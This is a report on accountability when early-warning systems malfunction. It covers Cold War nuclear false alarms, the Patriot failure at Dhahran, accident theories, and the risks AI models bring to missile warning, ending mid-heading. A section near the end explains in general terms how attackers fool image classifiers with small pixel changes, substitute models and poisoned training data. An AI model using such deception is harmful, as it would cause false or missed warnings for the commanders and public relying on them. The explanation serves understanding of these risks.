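# Accountability for malfunctioning AI in military and security early-warning systems

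## What warning systems do and what accountability means

An early-warning system is a set of sensors, computers, people and procedures that detects a possible threat and passes on an alarm in time for someone to act. Armies use these systems to watch for missiles and aircraft, intelligence agencies use them to judge whether an attack is coming, and police and civil authorities use them to tell people to take cover. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. Artificial intelligence (AI), which in this field mostly means software that has learned patterns from data, now does some of it, and governments plan to give it more.

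Warning systems can fail through false alarms, which warn of threats that do not exist, or missed warnings, where nobody gets a usable warning of a real threat. Either failure can kill people, and a false alarm of nuclear attack could start a war. Accountability means that a named party has to explain the failure, correct it, and, where warranted, bear a sanction or repair the harm.

### From sensor to response

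The American missile-warning system is well documented and shows how satellites and radars work together. Suppose a country fires one intercontinental ballistic missile at the United States. Infrared satellites usually detect it first, because its burning engine is hot enough to see from space. Six of these satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), sit in geostationary orbit, where each stays above the same part of the earth. Together with smaller satellites in lower orbits, they can detect a launch anywhere within seconds, according to an analyst in Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). Their predecessors, the Defense Support Program satellites, first flew in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026. Once the engine burns out, the missile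 gives off far less heat, and large ground radars take over as it climbs into their view.

A warning satellite sends brightness readings to the ground, where software has to work out which of them come from a rocket, because the old satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Part of this processing happens at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where the 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted new software for it on 23 September 2025. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation, described the software as faster, more accurate and more automated, but did not mention AI.

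People then judge what the data mean. General Thompson told a symposium covered by Asia Times that a warning officer has to detect the launch, work out where it came from and where it is going, decide who is under threat, and release the warning messages. The data also go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. NORAD tells both governments whether an attack is under way and what kind it is. Its commander calls this task "integrated tactical warning and attack assessment" (Guillot, 2026, *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*).

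Any one sensor can break or be fooled. US practice is therefore to seek confirmation from two sensors that rely on different physical effects, such as infrared and radar, before treating an attack as real. This rule is called dual phenomenology. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) did not find the term in any unclassified government document, though a Pentagon handbook describes the practice. Hays says the Pentagon issued that guidance in response to false alerts in 1979 and 1980, which did not involve AI. Even under this rule, Hays thinks an indication from the SBIRS infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

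The alarm is a series of conference calls over secure lines. Participants in the first call assess the early data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, participants in a missile attack conference confirm the details and coordinate the response, and those in a final conference oversee the sending of any nuclear orders. The calls link the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces. Each call follows a script that includes an accurate record of decisions, which investigators can use later.

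The response may be modest, such as missile-defence crews pointing their own radars at the track or soldiers at a threatened base running for shelter. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for missiles from submarines or for some hypersonic weapons. Detection, processing, assessment and the calls must all happen within that time.

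China has built similar sensors. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a Pentagon assessment that China uses large radars and infrared satellites so that it can launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads detonate.

### Where AI has entered

Four kinds of warning system matter here: missile warning, air defence, intelligence warning, and civil security alarms. AI is much more established in some than in others, and official announcements often leave it unclear what people already use and what someone only hopes to buy.

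Public sources describe many plans for AI in missile warning but few systems that are clearly in service. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was taking bids for software to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software is to issue alerts with confidence scores. The solicitation allows these alerts to go to an analyst who takes part in each step, to a person who supervises and can step in, or straight into an automated process, and these three arrangements have very different implications for accountability.

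Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* gives an example of a possible tool, an application that would help a missile-warning crew immediately identify the type of missile it is tracking. Hays describes a more ambitious system, also a design for the future, in which AI would combine American and allied radars and satellites into one network and hand the tracking of a missile from sensor to sensor.

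How far governments intend to go is disputed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, so the judgement carries weight. But it seems hard to reconcile with the Senate testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, in March 2025. Cotton said that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and saw opportunities to bring it into "the nuclear systems architecture". Chris McGuire, a former White House official, goes further in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, arguing that AI has to be throughout NC3, above all in early warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.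 The intention looks clear enough, but public evidence of a working system is missing.

Air defence covers aircraft, drones and shorter-range missiles, and its alarms are routine. In 2025 NORAD launched fighters 77 times, and sent fighters already on patrol another 136 times, to deal with unauthorised aircraft near Washington and in temporarily restricted airspace. That is about four responses a week, enough for a command to learn from experience how often its warnings are right, which nobody can do for warnings of nuclear attack.

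AI in this field is also closer to daily use. Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reported that Northern Command, which has the same commander as NORAD, has been moving to the Maven Smart System, an AI-driven platform that shares live data between commands. In August 2026, NORAD was still looking for comparable screens that combine data and alerts, according to Forecast International's *NORAD’s Two Paths Amid Modernization* (2026). Northrop Grumman formed a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026, and BAE has formed one with Scale AI. These partnerships are evidence that the firms want contracts, but they are weak evidence of what crews currently use.

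Intelligence warning is slower. Analysts gather signs over days or weeks that an opponent is preparing something, such as missile launchers leaving their garages, and write an assessment. Hensley, Caviness and colleagues argue in *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* that homeland defence depends on combining these long-range signs with short-range ones from sensors. The Pentagon has already deployed computer-vision models for object recognition through Project Maven, its programme for applying AI to intelligence. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that federal agencies were still piloting and experimenting with generative AI, which can summarise reports and draft text.

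Shanahan called language models too brittle and opaque to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since, so the criticism of their brittleness may be out of date. Shanahan's other worry still applies. A paragraph drafted by a model can pass unlabelled from one assessment into the next, until a leader relies on it without knowing that AI helped write it. Intelligence also affects how people interpret a missile alarm, since a crew that has heard for a week that war is near will find the alarm more believable. AI can therefore influence a nuclear warning even if it isn't part of the missile-warning system.

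Civil security alarms include sirens, emergency messages to phones, and alarms for schools, stations and streets. Companies sell object-recognition software that searches camera feeds for guns, and microphone networks with software designed to distinguish gunshots from fireworks. Language models could also draft or translate public alerts, which are short but must be written quickly and accurately.

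### What counts as a malfunction

For the purposes of accountability, a malfunction is any failure of the whole system to give a true and usable warning. This is broader than the everyday sense, in which a machine malfunctions when a part breaks, and it includes cases where every computer ran exactly as its programmers intended.

Under US Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on early warning, which newer rules may have replaced, missile warning should be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous", as summarised in Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*. A system can fall short on any of the four. A false alarm is inaccurate. A missed warning may come from a sensor that detected nothing, an outage, or an alert that arrived after the missile did. A corrupted message starts as a correct detection but is altered in transmission, for instance when a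 faulty link changes the number of missiles. A misleading display presents sound data in a way that leads a competent person to the wrong belief, as when a screen shows an exercise and a real attack in the same colours. An error caught before it does serious harm is a near miss, but it is still a malfunction.

Technical accounts often sort failures by cause. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from bidt, a German research institute for digital society, lists wrong or misread sensor data, transmission errors and computer errors. Such a list helps engineers make repairs, but defining failure this way can leave no one accountable for a false alarm, because the manufacturer could show that the software met its specification and the operator could show that the crew followed the manual.

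The wide definition includes events where nobody did anything wrong. Sensor data are often vague and incomplete, as bidt points out, and no complex system is free of error, so even a well-run one will sometimes raise a false alarm. Calling an event a malfunction means only that it needs an explanation, and whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question that comes later.

### The four parts of accountability

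The first duty is to explain what happened by reconstructing what the sensors recorded, how the software processed it, what the crew saw and what they did. AI makes this harder. Software that follows written rules gives the same answer each time, so an investigator can run the case again and watch. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, contrasts this with neural networks, which learn patterns from data and whose decisions are difficult to understand and sometimes impossible to repeat. An operator who has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model can often reproduce the output, but the reason for it may still be unclear. Secrecy is another obstacle, because an explanation may exist that only a few people with clearances can read. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that the way countries build AI into their militaries is "obviously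 a well-kept secret".

Someone must then attribute the failure, which means saying whose act or omission led to it. Many people and organisations could be responsible. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), American NC3 consists by some estimates of more than 200 separate systems across the services and commands, not counting other networks that feed into it. In 2018 the defence secretary put the head of Strategic Command in charge of the whole enterprise, yet Hays still finds too many responsibilities divided among other organisations. An AI model adds more candidates: the contractor that trained it, the squadron that accepted it, the headquarters that set its sensitivity, and the officer who believed its output.

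The officer is an easy person to hold accountable, but time pressure makes that choice doubtful. A person with two minutes and no independent source has very little real control over the result. Officers have disbelieved alarms before, including one bidt describes, so bidt overstates the problem when it says that staff with so little time "can only believe what the machine delivers". Cotton assured the Senate that AI would remain subordinate to the "accountability vested in humans", but did not say which humans. Some philosophers argue that in certain cases, which they call responsibility gaps, no person can fairly be held responsible.

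Operators have every reason to correct a faulty warning system, but it is hard to show that a repair succeeded. SBIRS went through a formal certification meant to establish that it performs exactly as intended, but the rules for certifying NC3 systems are classified, so outsiders cannot check a repaired system against them. Hays adds that newer networks of many small satellites may contribute to nuclear warning without any such certification. Software also changes faster than it used to. The programme behind the new processing software at Buckley delivers updates continuously, which speeds up repairs but also means that the version that failed may have been replaced before an investigator arrives.

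Accountability also means repairing the harm or punishing whoever caused it, through compensation, discipline, contract penalties or, rarely, prosecution. Contractors can argue that they built what the government ordered and approved. Governments can often plead immunity, the rule that a state cannot be sued unless it has consented or an exception applies. Even if both defenses fail, the evidence an injured person needs may be classified. Punishment can also take the place of correction. For example, a military service can discipline the officer on duty without fixing the display that misled them.

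## How hardware, software and procedures produce false warnings

Warning systems malfunctioned dangerously decades before they contained any AI. Four cases between 1979 and 1991 have unusually detailed records. Three were false alarms of nuclear attack, and in the fourth, an air-defence battery failed to track a real missile. American investigators never managed to reproduce the November 1979 failure, and they had trouble making the chip they blamed for the June 1980 alarms fail again, even though all four systems followed rules written by programmers, which ought to make a failure easy to reconstruct.

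### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a mass Soviet missile attack appeared on screens in NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The command post had scheduled a test of new warning software for that month, and staff planned to run it on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. Somehow the test data reached the operational system. It stayed there for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

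Staff were running a simulation on NORAD's 427M computers, which also processed live warnings. The simulation's output appeared on the regular display, and nobody could explain why. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape as a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be replicated. Four months after the event, he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

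The documents suggest that an earlier decision, rather than one technician's carelessness with a tape, was to blame for the false alarm. NORAD officials had recognised the danger of testing on the live computers and had asked for a separate machine, but their request failed for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote an explanation for President Carter, which the White House aide William Odom attached in full to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's crew could not tell at first that the attack was spurious, and rightly began the alert procedures. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of conference call. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there had noticed that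 these data contradicted the display. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars had found nothing, and the infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. By then the alarm had already set some aircraft moving. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency airborne command post, without the president aboard.

Accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted and how far it spread. Brown said it took under six minutes to reach a firm judgement, while the Air Force Historical Foundation says eight. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown had a reason to play down the episode, but he was writing a top-secret memo to a president who could check it, so his account probably deserves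 more weight on this point than an article written forty years later.

Brown concluded that the events offered "considerable reassurance", because people had overridden the computer's mistake. Seven months later Brown was much less reassured.

### The chip that wrote 2s, June 1980

NORAD sent a continuous stream of messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the June alarms to a faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that assembled these messages. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so the command posts received test messages that looked like reports of an attack.

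NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it showed no false warnings. The people best placed to judge an attack therefore had no way of knowing that their equipment was sending out false reports. The other command posts received conflicting reports because the 2s appeared in different places in different messages.

A small version of the problem had appeared on 28 May, according to Brown's memo to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). For six seconds SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same time the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. Nobody went on alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

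The alarm on 3 June began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time and lasted half an hour. The sequence below combines the senators' report, Brown's memo and a NORAD talking paper by an operations officer, Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*. Times are in minutes after the first false attack appeared on SAC's screen.

| Minute | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | A Pentagon screen briefly shows missiles classed as no threat | Budura |
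| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later more. SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch | Hart and Goldwater |
| 2 | SAC sounds its klaxon, and bomber and tanker crews run to their aircraft and start the engines | Budura |
| Soon after | SAC's screen clears. Crews shut down their engines but stay aboard | Hart and Goldwater |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles | Department of Defense |
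| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles | Department of Defense |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference, the lowest level of call | Budura |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false | Budura |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference | Budura |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off | Budura |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends | Department of Defense |
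| 33 | SAC ends its alert | Department of Defense |

Shortly after the first conference opened, the false count changed to 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already, which strongly suggested an error. Hart and Goldwater found that crews had three reasons to disbelieve the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts.

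It is hard to see why the duty officer moved up to a threat assessment conference nine minutes after NORAD had called the data false. Senators Hart and Goldwater thought the officer did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. In Brown's version, the officer raised the level and then asked for NORAD's assessment, as if the matter were still open. The senators' reading seems generous, since a threat assessment conference automatically sets off protective measures, and Pacific Command launched its aircraft simply because the conference had begun. The phone call between SAC and NORAD in the first minute is also uncertain, since only the senators mention it.

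The false warnings recurred on 6 June. NORAD had put its computers back in the 3 June configuration and installed a software trap to catch the error, but the trap failed. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the alternate command post's showed 2,020. SAC's crews again started their engines. The Pentagon's conference opened two minutes after the first false display and closed two minutes later, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes, apparently until the false numbers had stopped.

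According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault that day. Brown's memo, written the next day, mentions only that the fault recurred. If the senators are right, NORAD ran a test over live circuits to the bomber force seven months after test data had caused the November alarm. The senators also say the false attack started at 3:38 p.m., while NORAD's paper puts the start at 49 minutes past the hour.

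Accounts also differ on how far the alarm went. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists a threat assessment conference for 6 June. That is almost certainly a mistake. A White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), describes the alarm as contained below that level, and the senators' list of such conferences does not include one for 6 June.

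A famous anecdote may also date from the June 1980 alarm. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call from Odom at three in the morning reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was about to wake the president when Odom called back to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, following a memoir by Robert Gates, while Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, and 2,200 looks like a number the faulty chip could have produced. But Gates also remembered an exercise tape, which was part of the November alarm, so the anecdote may blend the two.

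The 46-cent chip became the accepted explanation, and the evidence that it was at fault was good but incomplete. Ford Aerospace, a contractor on the system, blamed the chip after analysing the failures, while three laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again. Writing 2s in place of zeros also does not explain the 9,000 missiles shown on 28 May or the 6 shown on 6 June. In the usual binary codes for digits, a 2 differs from a 0 by one bit, but a 6 or a 9 differs by two, so a single stuck bit cannot have produced every number on the screens.

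The chip failure was dangerous because messages used to test the line had the same format as attack reports, and the system did not check that outgoing messages matched what NORAD's computers had put into them. Chips fail all the time, so finding out exactly how this one failed would not have removed the hazard. GAO attributed the June alarms to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. Engineers later changed the test format and added the checks.

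### Real signals, wrong conclusion: Petrov in 1983

In other false alarms, a sensor detects something real and the system misjudges what it is. On 3 October 1979, an American radar picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported it as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom got a phone call about this alarm too, at four in the morning. The call left him wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

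The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was also of this kind. Satellites reported the launch of an American intercontinental missile, and then of four more. The usual explanation, given in bad.technology's popular account *The Petrov Incident*, is that the satellite system misidentified sunlight as rocket flames. The public record is much thinner than for the American cases, and one semi-official Russian history dates the incident to July.

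Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the satellite control centre, reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. Petrov later said his main reason was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, and five missiles were too few. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

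The Soviet Union would probably not have fired as soon as Petrov, the duty officer, confirmed the warning, though many retellings assume so and credit him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. Soviet plans at the time also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil before launching. A satellite alarm could at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command, which made the forces ready to retaliate but did not launch anything.

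Petrov still made a good decision under great pressure, even though the system was designed for computers, not people, to assess the data. Its designers were proud of this. When the computers got it wrong, the minister of defence reportedly spoke sternly to the chief designer.

Judging an alarm by whether it looks like the expected attack would have worked badly, though, against an enemy who really did begin with five missiles. In June 1980 the controllers dealt well with erroneous data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater doubted that they could have handled a real attack that arrived in the confusion afterwards.

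### A clock error at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 other people. A battery of the Patriot air-defence system, which combines a radar, a control computer and missile launchers, was defending the nearby air base, but its radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. No Patriot interceptors were fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

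GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the error. Once the radar detects an object that could be a Scud, the software uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The system then processes only the radar returns from a small window around that position, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the window, the system treats it as a Scud and can engage it. If the window is in the wrong place, the system discards the missile's return.

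The Patriot's clock stored the time since the computer started as a whole number of tenths of a second. To convert this count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary, 0.1 begins 0.000110011001100 and repeats for ever, so the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The times GAO calculated match a cut after 23 binary places, presumably with the remaining bit reserved for the sign. That would make the stored value 838,860 divided by 8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046, which is too small by about 0.000000095.

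An error that small does no harm at first, but it grows with every tick. In 100 hours the clock counts 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million tenths of a second. Multiplying by the error per tick gives 0.34 seconds, and a Scud covers several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated the effect for different running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
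|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO puts a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, or roughly 1,680 metres per second, which would make the final shift nearer 575 metres. The battery would have missed the Scud in either case. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 percent of the window after 8 hours, and Patriot officials said that tracking fails at 50 percent. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, tracking would fail after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

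The Army had most of this information two weeks earlier. On 11 February, the Israeli measurements reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software. Officials there thought the Israelis were unusual in running the system for 8 hours or more. The Army had designed the Patriot for Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours in one place, but in Saudi Arabia it guarded bases from fixed positions around the clock. The office released a software correction on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not specify how long. Nobody had used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit, although the calculation was simple.

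Switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

### Three theories of why accidents happen

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) compares the three main theories of such accidents, each of which implies a different answer to who should be accountable.

In his normal accidents theory, developed in the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads quickly to the next. An organisation running such a system needs central control to manage the tight coupling and people on the spot who can improvise to manage the complexity, but it cannot fully have both. The theory predicts that accidents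 will begin with novel and surprising combinations of events. If the theory is right, much of the responsibility lies with whoever decided to depend on such a system.

The false alarms of June 1980 fit this theory well. Engineers had added a sensible feature, the constant line check, which created a new way for a faulty chip to cause a false warning of war. The responses were also tightly coupled, since opening a conference was enough to launch an aircraft. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, applied the theory to these alarms and warned that they could have ended worse during a political crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. Reporters at the time asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning system and respond in kind, and an unnamed defence official would not rule it out.

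Accounts differ on how close the 1980 false alarms came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been close to unleashing nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because starting bomber engines in response to a false warning is a premature reaction that is still far from launching an attack.

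The November 1979 false warning is a weaker example of the theory than it looks. Ding describes it as a coincidence of training-tape data and a momentary circuit failure, which would fit the theory, but that account relies on the doubtful tape story. The way the test data escaped was a surprise, but NORAD's staff already knew that testing on live computers was risky and had asked for money to remove the risk. The Dhahran failure counts more clearly against the theory, because the clock error grew at a steady, predictable rate and the Army's specialists had understood and corrected it before anyone died.

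High reliability theorists are more hopeful. They have studied organisations with excellent safety records in dangerous work, such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. They attribute these records to habits like deferring to whoever has the most expertise, learning from small failures, and shifting authority up or down as the situation demands. The theory predicts that accidents come from lapses in those habits, which makes the commands that operate the system responsible.

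Officers quickly recognised the 1979 and 1980 alarms as false, and Petrov was willing to contradict a computer. Both support the theory, though Petrov's case may be better evidence about one officer than about the Soviet air defence forces. The American commands were much worse at learning. NORAD estimated that its equipment had been sending out false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this until June 1980. On 6 June, SAC's crews started their engines in response to the same kind of false display they had seen three days before. These failures suggest that even the command with the most dangerous warning job in the country was not consistently reliable, but they do not refute the theory, which is only that reliable organisations are possible.

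Ding's own theory concerns the earlier years when officials and contractors specify and write the software. Military projects have usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which requirements, design, coding and testing come one after another. Users try the system only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Ding predicts that accidents will come from foreseeable problems that the developers never heard about or could no longer afford to fix. On this account, responsibility extends to procurement officials and manufacturers.

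The best evidence comes from Ding's case study of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. During the system's development in the 1970s, an engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Crews instead had to work this out by comparing readings. The Navy's 153-page investigation report never mentioned RCA, the company that built the system.

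Ding also attributes the Dhahran failure to a gap between the Patriot's users and its software contractors. There was a gap, since the developers did not know how long crews kept the system running. But GAO's account places it between the crews and an Army office, which misjudged the running times, wrote the correction and sent the vague warning. Ding adds that a better Army culture could not have prevented the failure, which seems wrong. The Patriot had no built-in performance recorder. Israeli commanders attached portable recorders and found the shift, while American commanders refused them because they feared shutting the system down. An organisation devoted to learning from small failures would have wanted those recordings and would have told its crews to restart the computer every few hours.

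The 1979 and 1980 alarms are harder for Ding's theory to explain. GAO looked for a link between those failures and how the government had bought NORAD's computers, and found none. It blamed procedural errors and missing software checks. However, GAO was mainly examining procurement laws and regulations, a narrower subject than Ding's. It also found that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard computers that were inadequate for its work. This resembles the pattern of ignoring users that Ding describes, but GAO linked it to delays and lost capability, not to the false alarms.

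The software's authorship also gives mixed support. A contractor had written the software for the communications segment, where the June alarms arose. But NORAD's own staff were writing the software for the segment that displayed the simulated attack in November, so distance between contractor and user cannot explain that failure.

In 1981, GAO judged the November and June failures preventable, but expected false alarms like the one from the falling rocket body to happen again because nobody can build a system that covers every exception. This distinction applies across all three theories. On that view, a commander can fairly be held accountable for letting test data onto a live display, but has a much better defence when a radar misreads an object nobody had planned for.

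As a remedy, Ding proposes developing software in short cycles and involving users from the start. The Air Force did this with the planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and its developers fixed an outage within 12 hours. Continuous delivery is already the practice for the warning software at Buckley, but Ding doubts that it suits nuclear command and control if it means doing without fixed requirements.

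## How AI models and the people who read them go wrong

The computers behind the Cold War false alarms and the failure at Dhahran followed rules that programmers had written, and engineers who found a bad rule could correct it. A learned model has no such rules to correct, because a training process adjusts its millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The model can recognise things that nobody knows how to describe in rules, such as a launcher half hidden under trees, but it can also fail in new ways. The people who read its output can fail too, by believing it when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right.

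### Unfamiliar inputs and misleading confidence

Training fits a model to its examples but does little to prepare it for situations the examples leave out. A model that learned to recognise aircraft from clear daylight photographs may fail at dusk, over snow, or with a new camera. Missile warning is especially vulnerable because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to rely on test launches, space launches and simulations. A model that handles all of these well could still misread a real attack.

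Such errors are hard to notice because the model usually gives an answer anyway. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each possible class and convert the scores into shares that add up to one. In the usual conversion, called softmax, the share for class *i* is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n)),

where z_i is the raw score for that class. Suppose the software must choose between fighter, airliner and missile, and the raw scores are 6, 2 and 1. The share for "fighter" is then 403.4 / 413.5, or about 98 percent. If the object is really a weather balloon, the three shares must still add up to one, and "fighter" could still get 98 percent. The formula only compares the classes with each other, and "none of these" is not among them unless the developers add it.

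A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. Of 1,000 alerts marked 90 percent, about 900 should be true, and if only 700 are, the model is overconfident by 20 points. Ordinary training can make a model overconfident. A common method penalises the model by −ln(p) on each example, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the answer was already right. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores on training examples towards certainty, and some of that confidence carries over to new cases where it isn't justified.

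Developers can rescale the scores afterwards against a separate set of test data. But the correction works only while incoming data resemble that test set, so the scores are likely to become unreliable in the same conditions that make recognition fail, such as the first hours of a war. This matters for the alert software that the Defense Innovation Unit was seeking in September 2026, which is meant to attach a confidence score to each alert.

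Even a well-calibrated probability can mislead if it hides disagreement among the people whose views it combines. An opinion piece summarised in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* recalls the night in 2011 when President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. In the piece's hypothetical, an AI system merges their views into a probability of 63.7 percent. The president would have seen a precise figure but not the disagreement behind it, including which evidence each adviser had discounted.

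### Deliberate deception and shared errors

Armies have long used decoys and camouflage to deceive people. An attacker can also deceive a learned model with changes that a person would barely notice. The simplest case is a model that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever lowers the score for "missile launcher". Because every change lowers the score, the small effects add up. If the image has 10,000 pixels, the average weight is 0.01 in size, and each pixel changes by 0.02, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Modern networks are far more complicated, but the same method works on them because an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel affects the output.

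An attacker without a copy of the model can train a substitute and hope that whatever fools it also fools the original. Painting a pattern on a vehicle's roof, the real-world equivalent of altering pixels, is harder because the pattern has to work from many angles and in changing light. An attacker might also tamper with the training data in advance. Any of these methods could hide a real launcher, causing a missed warning, or make a lorry look like one, causing a false alarm. An analyst looking at the photograph might still see a lorry with an odd pattern on it, but an officer who sees only the model's label on a map cannot.

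Adding a second model helps less than it seems to if both learned from similar data. The chance that both are wrong about the same object is the chance that the first is wrong multiplied by the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. If each model is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25 percent of cases. If the second model instead repeats 60 percent of the first one's errors, both are wrong in 3 percent of cases, twelve times as often.

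A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. AI could introduce one into the two-sensor rule for missile warning, because if one model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, its mistake can produce a false confirmation. An opinion piece summarised by Head Topics raises the same concern about intelligence work, predicting that the CIA, the State Department and the military services will probably use the same few language models. A president could then receive several assessments that agree because they share a source. This is a forecast, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

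### Invented statements and the Chinese ship

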